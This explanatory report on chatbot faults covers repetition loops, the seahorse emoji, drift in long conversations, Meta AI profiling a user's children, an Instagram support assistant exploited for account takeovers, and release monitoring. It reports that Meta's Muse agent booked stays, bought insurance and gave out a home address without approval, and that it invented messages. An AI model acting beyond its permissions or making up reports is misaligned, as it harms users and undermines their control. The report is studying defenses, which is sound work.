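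Strange reactions to a string can have causes other than a rare token. Tang and colleagues cite a fault in Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, but *Opus 5 Glitch Text* explains it differently. The prompt "see the below", followed by a dash, made Claude write the missing text itself, as a base model would. When asked where the text came from, Claude attributed it to the user. The person who found the fault at first thought the chatbot was leaking other people's prompts, a far more serious problem that an operator would have to rule out quickly. A blogger who sent Claude punctuation 649 times describes a related trigger, a row of spaced dashes, in Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). One X user suggested that the model treated the user's message as unfinished. If so, fixing rare tokens would not help, but the app could mark the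 end of the message more clearly or the supplier could train the model on unfinished requests.

### Phrases that repeat themselves

Once a model has repeated a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Training text contains many refrains, lists and tables, where a line that has occurred three times in a row often occurs a fourth time, so the model learns to continue such patterns. Each repetition is then added to the context and makes the pattern stronger.

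Suppose the chance that a chatbot repeats a phrase again is 30% after the first repetition, 70% after the second and 99% after the tenth (invented figures). If the chance then stays at 99%, the phrase will appear another 99 times on average. A low temperature makes the loop harder to leave because it favors the most probable token, which is now the next one in the repeated phrase. At temperature zero, the loop may never end. Lowering the temperature to prevent incoherent text can therefore cause more loops.

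Google's Gemini produced memorable failures of this kind, which were reported between June and early August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In one case, Gemini had repeatedly failed to fix a bug in a Reddit user's code. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) reports that the chatbot called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and finally "all possible and impossible universes", and then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. The text illustrates the mechanism well, as Gemini first repeated the same sentence with a different ending each time, and then dropped the ending.

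On 7 August, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and wrote that Google was working on a fix. The next day, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that a complete fix was still in progress, according to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*.

A loop explains the 86 repetitions but not why Gemini insulted itself. The insults may come from the training text, since programmers often curse themselves in forum posts after repeated failures, but Google has not confirmed this. Kilpatrick also didn't say whether an update had made loops more common, so a newer fault may have added to the old weakness. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes a case where the damage went beyond text. In a screenshot from June, Gemini called itself a fool and then deleted the code files it had created.

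Loops are easier to detect automatically than most faults in this section. Software can stop the reply when, say, the same six tokens have occurred ten times in a row, delete the repetitions and try again with a slightly higher temperature. But this also interrupts repetition that the user wants, such as when a teacher asks for the same sentence 50 times on a worksheet. Another remedy lowers the score of every token already in the reply. This penalty makes loops rarer, but a strong one can ruin program code, which has to repeat brackets and variable names.

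A limit on output length at least contains the waste from a repetition loop. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the model repeated an exclamation mark in its reasoning until it filled a context of 256,000 tokens. The model had been available on NVIDIA's service for less than an hour or so, and the user expected early bugs. The servers may have been at fault, so an operator should check them before blaming the model.

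### Answers the model has no token for

In September 2025, people began asking chatbots whether there was a seahorse emoji. There isn't one, but ChatGPT often said yes, displayed a different emoji, acknowledged the mistake, then tried again and failed again. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Claude did little better. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* (2025) quotes a Gemini reply in which the chatbot called itself "a prison for emojis".

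Part of the explanation is a false belief, which many people share, that a seahorse emoji exists. Theia Vogel, an independent researcher quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may have picked it up from people or inferred it from the many other sea animal emojis. A proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

A false belief alone would produce only one wrong "yes", so the stammering has a further cause, which Brian Huang explains in a passage quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*. Before each token, the model computes a list of numbers that roughly represents what should come next. Its last layer compares this list with the list for every token and gives the closest matches the highest scores. For a seahorse emoji, the model combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but no token matches the combination.

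A toy version with three numbers shows what happens. Suppose the model computes 1 for "sea animal", 1 for "horse" and 1 for "emoji". The score of a token is the sum of the products, position by position:

| Candidate | Sea animal | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

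There is no seahorse emoji, so a model trying to produce one outputs a fish or a horse instead. It cannot detect the error before the token is chosen. Once the wrong emoji is in the context, it doesn't fit the sentence, so the model writes a correction, computes the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji", and gets another wrong emoji. Spicker, a blogger, points out that a model may contain a lot of information about the world but lack information about which tokens it can produce.

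Futurism instead linked the replies to the sycophancy of OpenAI's models, and heise online thought ChatGPT was too inclined to give a definite answer. Sycophancy might explain the first "yes", but it hardly explains why the chatbot kept contradicting itself.

An operator can add a line to the system prompt saying that the emoji does not exist. This is quick, but it lengthens every conversation to fix one question and does nothing for other emojis that people wrongly remember. Training the model to answer "no" also fixes only the one emoji, unless the examples teach it to check in general. A reasoning model can draft an answer and discard it before the user sees it, but the user waits longer.

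Counting letters is a related difficulty, because a model gets tokens rather than letters. On 13 September 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It said three, but there are four. According to Landymore's *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (2026), it spelled the word correctly several times and still insisted on three. Tokens may explain the first answer but not the later ones, since by then the letters were in the conversation. Its earlier wrong answers were there too, and probably made it more likely to say "three" again, much as repeating a phrase makes a model more likely to repeat it.

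The chatbot also said that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could delegate questions to a stronger one but had not done so. According to OpenAI's July 2026 description, quoted in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (Willison, 2026), the voice model passes on questions that need web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work, and keeps talking while it waits for the result.

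A hand-over can fail to happen because somebody or something must first recognise that the question is hard. Counting the letters of a word sounds easy, so it may not trigger one. Husk asked why an objection from the user didn't trigger one either, and the employee called this a "good point". A simple rule to hand over after the second objection would have caught this case. But users also object to correct answers, and each needless hand-over delays a spoken conversation and uses more computing power.

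Switching to a stronger model is not always the right fix. In April 2026 Altman admitted that ChatGPT's earlier voice model could not keep time, after a user asked it to time a mile run and got an invented result. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) reports that he called this "a known issue" and thought a good solution might take another year. The chatbot needed access to a clock. Until it has one, telling runners that it cannot time them would serve them better than inventing a result. If the fault lasts another year, it will be closer to an accepted limit than to a glitch.

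### Conversations that go on too long

Microsoft's Bing chatbot had another old weakness, which long conversations exposed within days of its opening to testers in February 2023. In a conversation of about two hours with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company had not intended. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day. Four days later it raised the limits to six and 60.

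The five-turn cap worked without any change to the model, and Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns. But someone with a longer task, such as planning a trip or revising a letter, had to start again after the fifth answer, with none of the earlier details in the context.

One plausible reason long conversations go wrong is that the operator's instructions make up a shrinking share of the context. If the system prompt has 1,500 tokens and each exchange adds 300, the prompt is half of the context after five exchanges but less than 5% after 100. Its influence may not shrink at the same rate, but it competes with more text. Another plausible reason is that the chatbot's earlier replies act as examples, so one slightly inappropriate reply makes another a little more likely.

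Some of the apparent drift may occur only because longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. If every reply had the same 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a conversation with 200 replies would have an 18% chance of at least one violation, even if the model got no worse as it went on. To tell this effect from real drift, a tester has to compare failure rates at different points in the conversation, such as the fifth reply and the hundredth.

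OpenAI says that real drift occurs in long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), it wrote that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rates by conversation length. It said that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which is a minor interruption for users but doesn't shorten the context if they return to the same conversation.

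Later figures are more encouraging but hard to combine. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 95% rate cannot rise by 50%, so the newer tests must have been harder or the starting point lower. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% figure could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the May 2026 tests used conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations.

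Starting a new conversation removes the accumulated text, but it may also remove signs that a user is at risk. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and asks about doses of medicine in the next, the question may seem harmless to a model that sees only the second chat. Memory can carry the first chat over, but THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) points out that references to earlier conversations make it harder to keep safeguards consistent.

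OpenAI has a separate model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT uses these notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note may lead ChatGPT to give someone oddly cautious answers, and everyone with a note gives up some privacy for the protection.

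## Faults in what the app lets the chatbot see and do

An inaccurate safety note may make ChatGPT oddly cautious, but it affects only one person's conversations. An app can give a chatbot a much wider reach. It may let the chatbot post from an account that other users see, read the user's contacts and old posts, change settings, or spend money. A mistake that would only seem odd in a private chat can then mislead or harm people who never asked the chatbot anything.

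### What an app adds to a chatbot

In April 2024, a parent asked a private Facebook group about New York school programmes for children who are both gifted and disabled. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, replied that it had such a child and named the school the child had attended. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială Meta dă sfaturi de părinte pe Facebook*, which relays a Sky News report, quotes the AI researcher Aleksandra Korolova as saying that the chatbot answered automatically because no member had replied within an hour. The parent would have known in a one-to-one chat that a program was inventing a child, but members of the group expected replies from other parents, and someone could have chosen a school because of this one.

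A chatbot with its own account has a profile and a lasting record of posts. Meta ran several such accounts as an experiment. One of them, "Liv", described itself as a Black queer mother and posted AI-generated pictures of its children at the beach. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) describes a chat in which another, "Grandpa Brian", claimed that its creators had interviewed 100 retirees through a charity that does not exist. The profiles were labelled as AI, so the false life stories were partly a design choice. The fault Meta named was a bug in the app that affected people's ability to block the accounts, and Meta said it was removing the accounts to fix the bug.

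A chatbot's misunderstandings are more serious when it has access to the user's contacts or account tools. If a chatbot without access to contacts confuses two people called Anna, the user can correct it, but one that can send messages may write to the wrong Anna. Similarly, a chatbot that misunderstands "get rid of my old photos" gives useless advice if it can only write, but may delete the photos if it has a function for that.

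### The Story on My AI's profile

Snap opened My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all Snapchat users on 19 April, according to Everything PR's *Snapchat My AI* (2023). Users could rename the chatbot, design an avatar for it and bring it into conversations with friends. By August, more than 150 million people had sent it over 10 billion messages, according to Snap figures cited in Sweezy's *Snapchat Dismisses AI Chatbot's Freaky Antics As A Glitch*.

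On the evening of 15 August 2023, My AI's account posted a Story that any Snapchat user could see. One user wrote that it lasted one second, but Cottrell's *Snapchat experiences 'temporary outage' as My AI chatbot posts own Story* describes a clip of a few seconds. The Story showed two plain areas of colour meeting along a line, which many people took for a wall and a ceiling. One user asked whether Snapchat had posted a picture of his own ceiling.

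My AI also stopped answering messages. When it did reply, it said it had "encountered a technical issue" or didn't understand the question, according to Fox Business' *Snapchat users alarmed, express horror*. Snapchat's support account told users that it needed to investigate further and asked them to submit a ticket. Many users then reported that the Story had disappeared. Some joked that the chatbot had become sentient, and others said they had deleted the app out of fear.

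Snap gave several news outlets the same sentence: "My AI experienced a temporary outage that's now resolved." That accounts for the missing replies but not for the Story. A spokesperson also told TechCrunch that My AI did not yet have a Stories feature, which makes the post harder to explain. Snap does not appear to have published a technical explanation since, so any account of the cause is a guess. The possibilities differ in how much they would explain:

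| Possible cause | The Story | The failed replies |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote a request to post | Only if the app's code accepted it | No |
| A feature flag switched on an unfinished Stories function | Yes | Only if the same change broke the chat |
| An employee posted from the account by mistake, perhaps during a test | Yes | Only if Snap then switched the chat off |
| The app attached somebody else's clip to My AI's account | Yes | Only if the account system had a wider fault |
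| Snap's servers or OpenAI's model were unavailable | No | Yes |

The model probably did not cause the post on its own, because it produced text and something else had to supply the picture and publish it. Sweezy suggests that My AI may have used a Stories function before its planned release. It is also plausible that an employee posted the clip by accident, since one second of a wall looks like something a person records by mistake, though this is weak evidence. The worst possibility for users is that the app published a private clip from somebody's phone. The only evidence for this is one man's question about his ceiling, and many ceilings would have matched the picture.

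My AI may have stopped replying because of the Story. Snap could have switched off the chat while it removed the post, or a rush of people asking about the wall could have overloaded the service. My AI's own answers would not have been evidence, whether it denied being able to post or said it had posted, just as Grok's comment on its own gibberish was not evidence.

My AI is still part of Snapchat in 2026. In 2023, users had to pay to remove it from their chat list. Free users can now unpin or clear it, according to fone.tips' *How to Remove My AI From Snapchat (Free or Plus 2026)*. Snap has also announced a separate assistant, Specs Intelligence, which draws on outside accounts that users choose to connect. The first public version can connect to Google accounts but does not make suggestions unprompted, according to Engadget's *Snap introduces a standalone AI assistant, Specs Intelligence*.

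### Suggested questions about a user's children

My AI's Story puzzled people but apparently disclosed nothing about them. In September 2026, a Meta AI feature did more damage by drawing on a family's years of posts. Kalie Robins, a mother from Utah, had shared a video of herself singing in a car with one of her daughters. Below the video, Meta AI offered a question to tap, "Who is the child passenger?"

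When Robins tapped the suggestion, the chatbot named the girl and then her sister. TRT Haber's *Annenin paylaşımı Meta'yı değişikliğe zorladı* describes how the chatbot inferred the girls' ages from birthday posts and birth announcements, found a photo and birth details their grandmother had posted, and guessed their school years. The chatbot also listed favourite books, beaches and hiking routes. It then suggested asking where Robins lived, and tried to work that out from old and new posts.

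Robins described the experience in an Instagram video that went viral. "It starts pulling completely separate information for each of my kids," she said, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026).

Meta spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby conceded that the feature had "missed the mark" and should not have prompted such personal questions, Attack of the Fanboy (2026) reports. Meta said it had fixed the problem. But El-Kassaby also said that Meta AI answers only from content the person asking can already see, according to Infobae's *Meta revisará las sugerencias de su IA ante la queja* (2026). Meta suggested that the chatbot's information about the children came partly from videos in which Robins had named them.

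If that is correct, the software checked access properly and the harm still occurred. A birthday post gives an age, a grandmother's post gives a place of birth, and holiday pictures show where a family likes to walk. Few strangers would have the patience to find and connect posts that relatives made years apart, but a chatbot can do it in seconds. If the posts were public, a stranger watching the video could have got the same profile with one tap.

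Meta described its fix as a change to the suggestions. Someone who types the question may still get an answer from the same posts, because the feature is meant to answer questions about visible content. The suggestions fit the definition of a glitch because Meta had not intended them and removed them, but combining a family's posts into a profile is closer to a design choice.

Robins and Meta also disagree about a family photo that the chatbot displayed. Robins says she had deleted it years before. Meta says she deleted it shortly before making her video and that a temporary error kept it visible for a while. The deletion record would settle this, but only Meta has it. Even if Meta is right, the chatbot could still see a deleted photo, which is a fault that a correct access check can't prevent if the software runs it on an outdated copy of the data.

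### A missing identity check at Instagram

Meta's support assistant for Instagram could help people who had lost access to their accounts. From about 17 April 2026 until early June, attackers used it to take over other people's accounts. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Zack Whittaker, 2026) reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to the breach notice it filed in Maine. An attacker who got in could see the owner's date of birth, contact details and direct messages. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

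A service usually sends a password reset link to an address it already has on file, which protects the account if a stranger requests a reset. The assistant accepted a different address, and the software behind it sent the link there. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were not vulnerable.

Meta says in its notice that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path left out the comparison between the address supplied and the one on file. Press reports had described hackers tricking the chatbot. Meta has an interest in defending its AI, and its wording is odd for a tool that gave away thousands of accounts. Still, it is useful to distinguish the model, which had to understand a request for help, from the code that had to decide whether the person was entitled to it.

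The definition of a glitch covers ordinary use, so it excludes the attackers' deliberate misuse but includes the underlying bug. A user who mistyped an email address could have had a reset link sent to a stranger.

Meta disabled the assistant, removed the code path that allowed it to reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots for similar faults. Training the model to recognise suspicious requests would have been a poor substitute. Even if it caught 99.9% of them, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Ordinary code that compares two email addresses avoids this problem because it gives the same answer every time.

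### Messages that seemed to belong to someone else

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks such as answering emails, booking appointments and shopping. People had downloaded it more than 10 million times by mid-November. On 18 November, Reuters published an investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about Muse. The Straits Times carried the report under the title *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

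One employee used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing trips. In early November it added "two bank updates", listing $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse or connected a bank account, and feared it was sending him another person's balances. Colleagues got messages about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed. Many of these messages read like replies to questions someone else had asked.

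Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents". He said many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations that Meta had already dealt with. Reuters could not establish whether Muse was disclosing real data or inventing it.

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió* (2026) also reports a possible cause from the same investigation. A member of the Meta team responsible for Muse wrote in early November that the agent seemed to make up messages because its instructions pushed it to write to users between sessions. The made-up messages tended to be about uncomfortable subjects, such as money and security. This explanation is plausible because a model that has to send an update when it has no news must either write an empty message or invent something, and it can generate a balance with exact cents as easily as a round number.

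Ugo Nwune, a software engineer, had an experience that also fits this explanation. After two days without using Muse, he got a message saying that it couldn't check his email because he hadn't connected Gmail, yet the message mentioned an email from Anthropic. The Hindi news site Live Hindustan, relaying a Business Insider article, reports that Meta blamed a product bug that produced wrong information and said there was no privacy breach.

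But Roberts said "many" of the messages were hallucinations, which leaves the others unexplained. A member of Meta's team had also described a similar case in late September as a temporary glitch resolved the same day, but employees were still reporting such messages in November. Infobae describes another employee who received an offer to write to someone selling a coffee table. Muse's explanation was that it had included data from a delivery "that doesn't seem to be yours". The model could have invented both the coffee table and the explanation, so this apparent admission doesn't prove there was a leak.

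Meta could probably settle much of this by checking its records for a customer with exactly those two balances at those two banks. Finding one would make a leak almost certain, while finding none among the people who connected a bank account to Muse would make it much more likely that the chatbot made the balances up. Meta has not published such a check.

Two dozen posts don't establish a failure rate either. Meta told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions from the public. It has also disclosed that about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day, so Muse may have up to 2.5 million daily users if each download led to an account. Even if only one in 10,000 of them got a stray message, that would be 250 people a day.

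### How one person's data reaches another

An app can show one user's data to another even when the model makes no mistake. On 20 March 2023, for example, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in the list beside their own chat. OpenAI took the service offline and, four days later, published a technical explanation.

OpenAI's servers kept copies of user information in a cache to reduce the load on the main database. They reached the cache through a pool of shared connections. On each connection, they matched answers to requests in order, so the first answer went with the first request. A bug in an open-source library could disrupt this order and match a request with the wrong answer.

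Suppose Anna opens ChatGPT, and a server requests her conversation titles from the cache. She closes the page immediately, so the server cancels the request, but the cache has already received it and sends the titles anyway. The connection returns to the pool with Anna's titles still unread. When the server uses the same connection to request Ben's titles, it reads Anna's as the response. Ben sees her titles, and his own may then be shown to the next person whose request uses that connection.

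Most of these mismatches caused an error message because the leftover answer was not the type the server expected. The leak happened when the types matched, such as when both answers were lists of titles. The bug had done little harm until early that morning, when OpenAI changed its servers and unintentionally caused many more cancelled requests.

Chat titles alone can reveal an illness or a planned divorce. More seriously, OpenAI found that the same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to fix it and added a check that cached data belonged to the user requesting it.

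A badly chosen cache key, the label under which the software stores an answer, can have the same effect. If an app stores Anna's appointments under "appointments, 20 March" instead of "Anna, appointments, 20 March", Ben gets hers when he asks about the same day. Session handling, the code that keeps track of who is logged in, can also mix up users. If a server stores the current user in a variable that all requests share, Ben's request may overwrite Anna's name while the server is still gathering her data, and her chatbot then receives his messages.

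These old faults are harder to recognise in a chatbot. Users can see that a list with the wrong titles is not theirs, but when the wrong data enters a model's context, the model may work it into a friendly reminder in its usual tone. The result looks just like a hallucination to anyone who can't see that context, which is why nobody outside Meta can tell where the two bank balances came from.

### Actions and permissions on users' devices

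Muse sometimes made bookings and purchases as well as writing text. According to the internal posts, it booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Infobae, citing Ars Technica, reports that Muse signed an employee up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

A user named Matt J. Robb reported that Muse negotiated the sale of his keyboard with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the address and arranged for him to come between 8 and 10 in the evening. The buyer arrived at about 9:15. At 9:27, Muse sent him the message "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer eventually left, and Muse apologised.

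Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* points to a gap between permitting a task and approving each action it involves. Robb presumably wanted Muse to talk to buyers, since Meta advertises that use, but he says he never approved the deal or the meeting. Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages and making purchases. The screenshots suggest that Muse treated the address and the meeting as part of the sale, but only Meta's logs could show why.

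A similar disagreement about scope arose over Signal, a messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's Signal message, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. Reuters asked staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to help reproduce this. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages from the phone's notifications. On an Apple laptop, it read them using screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities operate a computer. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

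IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that Muse accessed the messages without breaking Signal's encryption, because they were already readable on the device. The users had granted the permissions during setup, and Meta and Google both stress that this requires a deliberate choice. But someone who lets an assistant see notifications may be thinking of delivery updates and not realise that private messages appear there too.

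In another case, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, reported in September that Muse had copied 187,000 lines of his messages from his Mac although he had left full disk access switched off. Meta called this a bug, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages*. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that the complaints have since led several US states to investigate.

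### Permissions enforced outside the model

These incidents support letting the model propose actions but having ordinary code outside the model decide whether the app carries them out. An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never message anyone without asking", is not enough, because it only makes the unwanted action less likely.

Suppose a user writes, "Tell Grandma I'll call at six," and the model requests the message. The app's code adds the sender's identity from the login session, where the model can't change it. It then checks whether this user has allowed the chatbot to send messages and whether the recipient is in the user's contacts. If the action needs approval, the app shows the exact recipient and text, and sends the message only after the user taps to approve it. This gives the user a chance to notice if the model has picked the wrong recipient.

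Before the app adds a document, post or bank balance to the context, its code should check the item's owner and audience to confirm that the person asking is allowed to see it. A model that never receives another user's data cannot disclose it, even if it makes a mistake or someone words a question to trick it. The operator should also give the chatbot only the access it needs. An assistant that summarises appointments needs to read the calendar but not delete entries, and one that only chats does not need permission to publish a Story.

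The rule would have helped to very different degrees in the cases above:

| Incident | Check in ordinary code | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| My AI's Story | Reject every Story from the chatbot's account | An employee or another program may be able to bypass the check |
| Instagram takeovers | Send reset links only to the address on file | The owner's email account may itself be in the wrong hands |
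| ChatGPT's titles | Match the owner of the data to the user asking | The record of ownership may be wrong |
| Muse's Airbnb booking | Require a tap that confirms the price and terms | The user may tap without reading |
| Questions about Robins's children | Match each post's audience to the user asking | Permitted posts still add up to a profile |
| Muse's bank balances, if invented | None that controls access | The text contains no real data to protect |

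Code can limit the effects of a false sentence but can't stop the model from writing it. An app could refuse to display any bank balance that doesn't come from a connected account, which would have caught the two balances in the fishing chat. It couldn't check every claim in free text this way, and certainly not one about an invented child. A cruder limit would let the agent write between sessions only in response to a real event, such as an incoming email.

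Moving a decision into code also does not help if the code omits the check. Instagram's password resets already ran through ordinary software, and Meta located the bug there. The advantage of using code is that engineers can submit a wrong address and see whether the software rejects it, and the result does not depend on how the request is worded.

Meta had safeguards of this kind around Muse. It runs each agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud, and uses a separate security layer called Sentinel to stop unauthorised actions. The virtual machine helps keep one user's agent away from another's if the systems feeding data into it are sound, but it does not restrict what the app reads on the user's phone once the phone grants access. Sentinel can stop an agent from giving a buyer an address only if its definition of "unauthorised" covers that.

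Apple and Google make the operating systems, so they can enforce limits even if the app company doesn't, as the iPhone did in Reuters' test. On 16 November Apple released a test version of macOS that separates accessibility access from broader control of the device. Reuters judged that this effectively closed the route to Signal's messages, but IBTimes UK reports that permissions users had already granted would stay in force, so people who installed Muse earlier may have to withdraw them by hand. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, wants app developers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits to AI agents and operating systems to enforce this. That would protect people who write to Muse users but never agreed to Meta's terms, though it would also prevent users who want help with their Signal messages from getting it.

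Each confirmation slows an agent down, and people who must approve 30 steps a day will probably stop reading the requests. A sensible compromise is to ask only before actions that cost money, reach other people or are hard to undo. This still requires judgement, because a message to a buyer may be a harmless answer about a keyboard's colour or may contain a home address.

Automatic limits can also block legitimate use. In October 2026 Meta's protections took the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, offline shortly before a day of demonstrations, and many users suspected political censorship. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesman Andy Stone, who said that a tool based on Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account in sudden bursts, at about four times the earlier volume, and that the security system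 took this for a bot. The system was right that software was doing the reading, but Meta called the restriction a mistake. Slowing the requests or asking the account's owner to confirm them would have contained a runaway tool without taking the account offline.

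## How operators notice that something is wrong

Meta's security system flagged the No Kings account because requests are easy to count. The quality of replies is harder to measure, and a chatbot can get much worse while still answering every message promptly. Operators therefore check for problems at several stages, from testing before a release to reading complaints on social media afterward. Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it concerns an assistant and a coding tool rather than chatbots inside social apps.

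### Before users get the change

Operators first run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts that give results within minutes or hours. A large loss of skill is obvious, but detecting a small one takes many questions. Suppose the old version answers 80% of questions correctly and the new one 77%. If each version gets different questions, the operator needs about 2,900 per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 500 per version, luck alone often produces a gap of two or three points. Giving both versions the same questions reduces the number needed.

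Adding test questions doesn't help if none of them cover the fault. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the length limit in Claude Code passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed the harm. Tests also tend to use short, new conversations, so they rarely reveal faults in memory or old sessions.

Code review can catch some of these faults even earlier. After the caching bug in Claude Code, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the faulty change again. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but missed it when it used the older model, Opus 4.6. This test covered only one bug, and Anthropic did not say how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

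Employees usually try a new version before the public does. Within days they may notice oddities that nobody thought to test for, such as the goblins at OpenAI. But they see only a tiny sample of replies. If 2,000 employees each get 20 replies a day, a fault that affects one reply in a million reaches one of them about every 25 days, while a service that sends 4 billion replies a day produces that fault 4,000 times daily. Employees may also run different software from the public. Many at Anthropic used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, and the company has promised that more of them will use the exact public version.

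### Trying a change on some users

In a canary release, the operator first sends a small share of live traffic, say 1%, to the new version. It compares the new version's results with the old version's over the same hours, so that a busy evening or a news event affects both. Crashes and long delays appear within minutes, while a slight decline in quality may take days to appear.

The operator can divide traffic by user or by server. Dividing by user keeps each person on the same version throughout a conversation, so faults that build up over several turns can appear. Dividing by server lets the operator test new chips or kernels, but the few servers in the canary group may not include the configuration that fails. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025 and still missed its three server faults.

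A canary can also be too short to reveal a bug. The caching bug affected only sessions that resumed after a pause of more than an hour, so a 30-minute canary would have missed it. Operators can reduce this risk with a soak period, which is a minimum time that a change must run without problems before it reaches more people. A soak period also delays useful changes, and an urgent repair may have to skip it.

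An A/B test also splits users between versions, but it is meant to show which version works better for them, while a canary is meant to show whether a change breaks something. The operator assigns users to the versions at random, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Such tests usually run for days or weeks because people need time to change their habits.

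These measures can favour the worse version, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o, because users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Usage can also mislead, since someone who gets a useless answer may ask the same question three more times, which looks like greater interest. Someone who gives up leaves no rating. An operator can guard against this by choosing in advance some measures that will block a release if they worsen, even if satisfaction rises, such as the share of replies that agree with a false claim. Following users for longer also helps, but delays the decision.

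### Watching the live service

After the release, software can check every reply, or a sample, for signs of trouble. The times below are rough estimates for a busy service.

| Measure | Catches | Misses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that fail or time out | Crashes and overload | Bad replies that arrive normally | Seconds to minutes |
| Characters from an unexpected script | Thai or Chinese in an English reply | Word salad made of English words | Minutes |
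| Reply length | Cut-off replies, loops, an overly strict length limit | Wrong answers of normal length | Minutes to hours |
| Repeated text | Loops | Errors that occur only once | During the reply |
| Automated graders | Incoherent, rude or irrelevant replies | Faults outside the grader's instructions | Minutes to hours |

Simple measures need exceptions. A user who asks for a Thai translation should get Thai characters, so the software has to compare the reply with the request. Reply length also changes whenever the operator releases a model that writes longer replies, which can hide a fault that begins on the same day.

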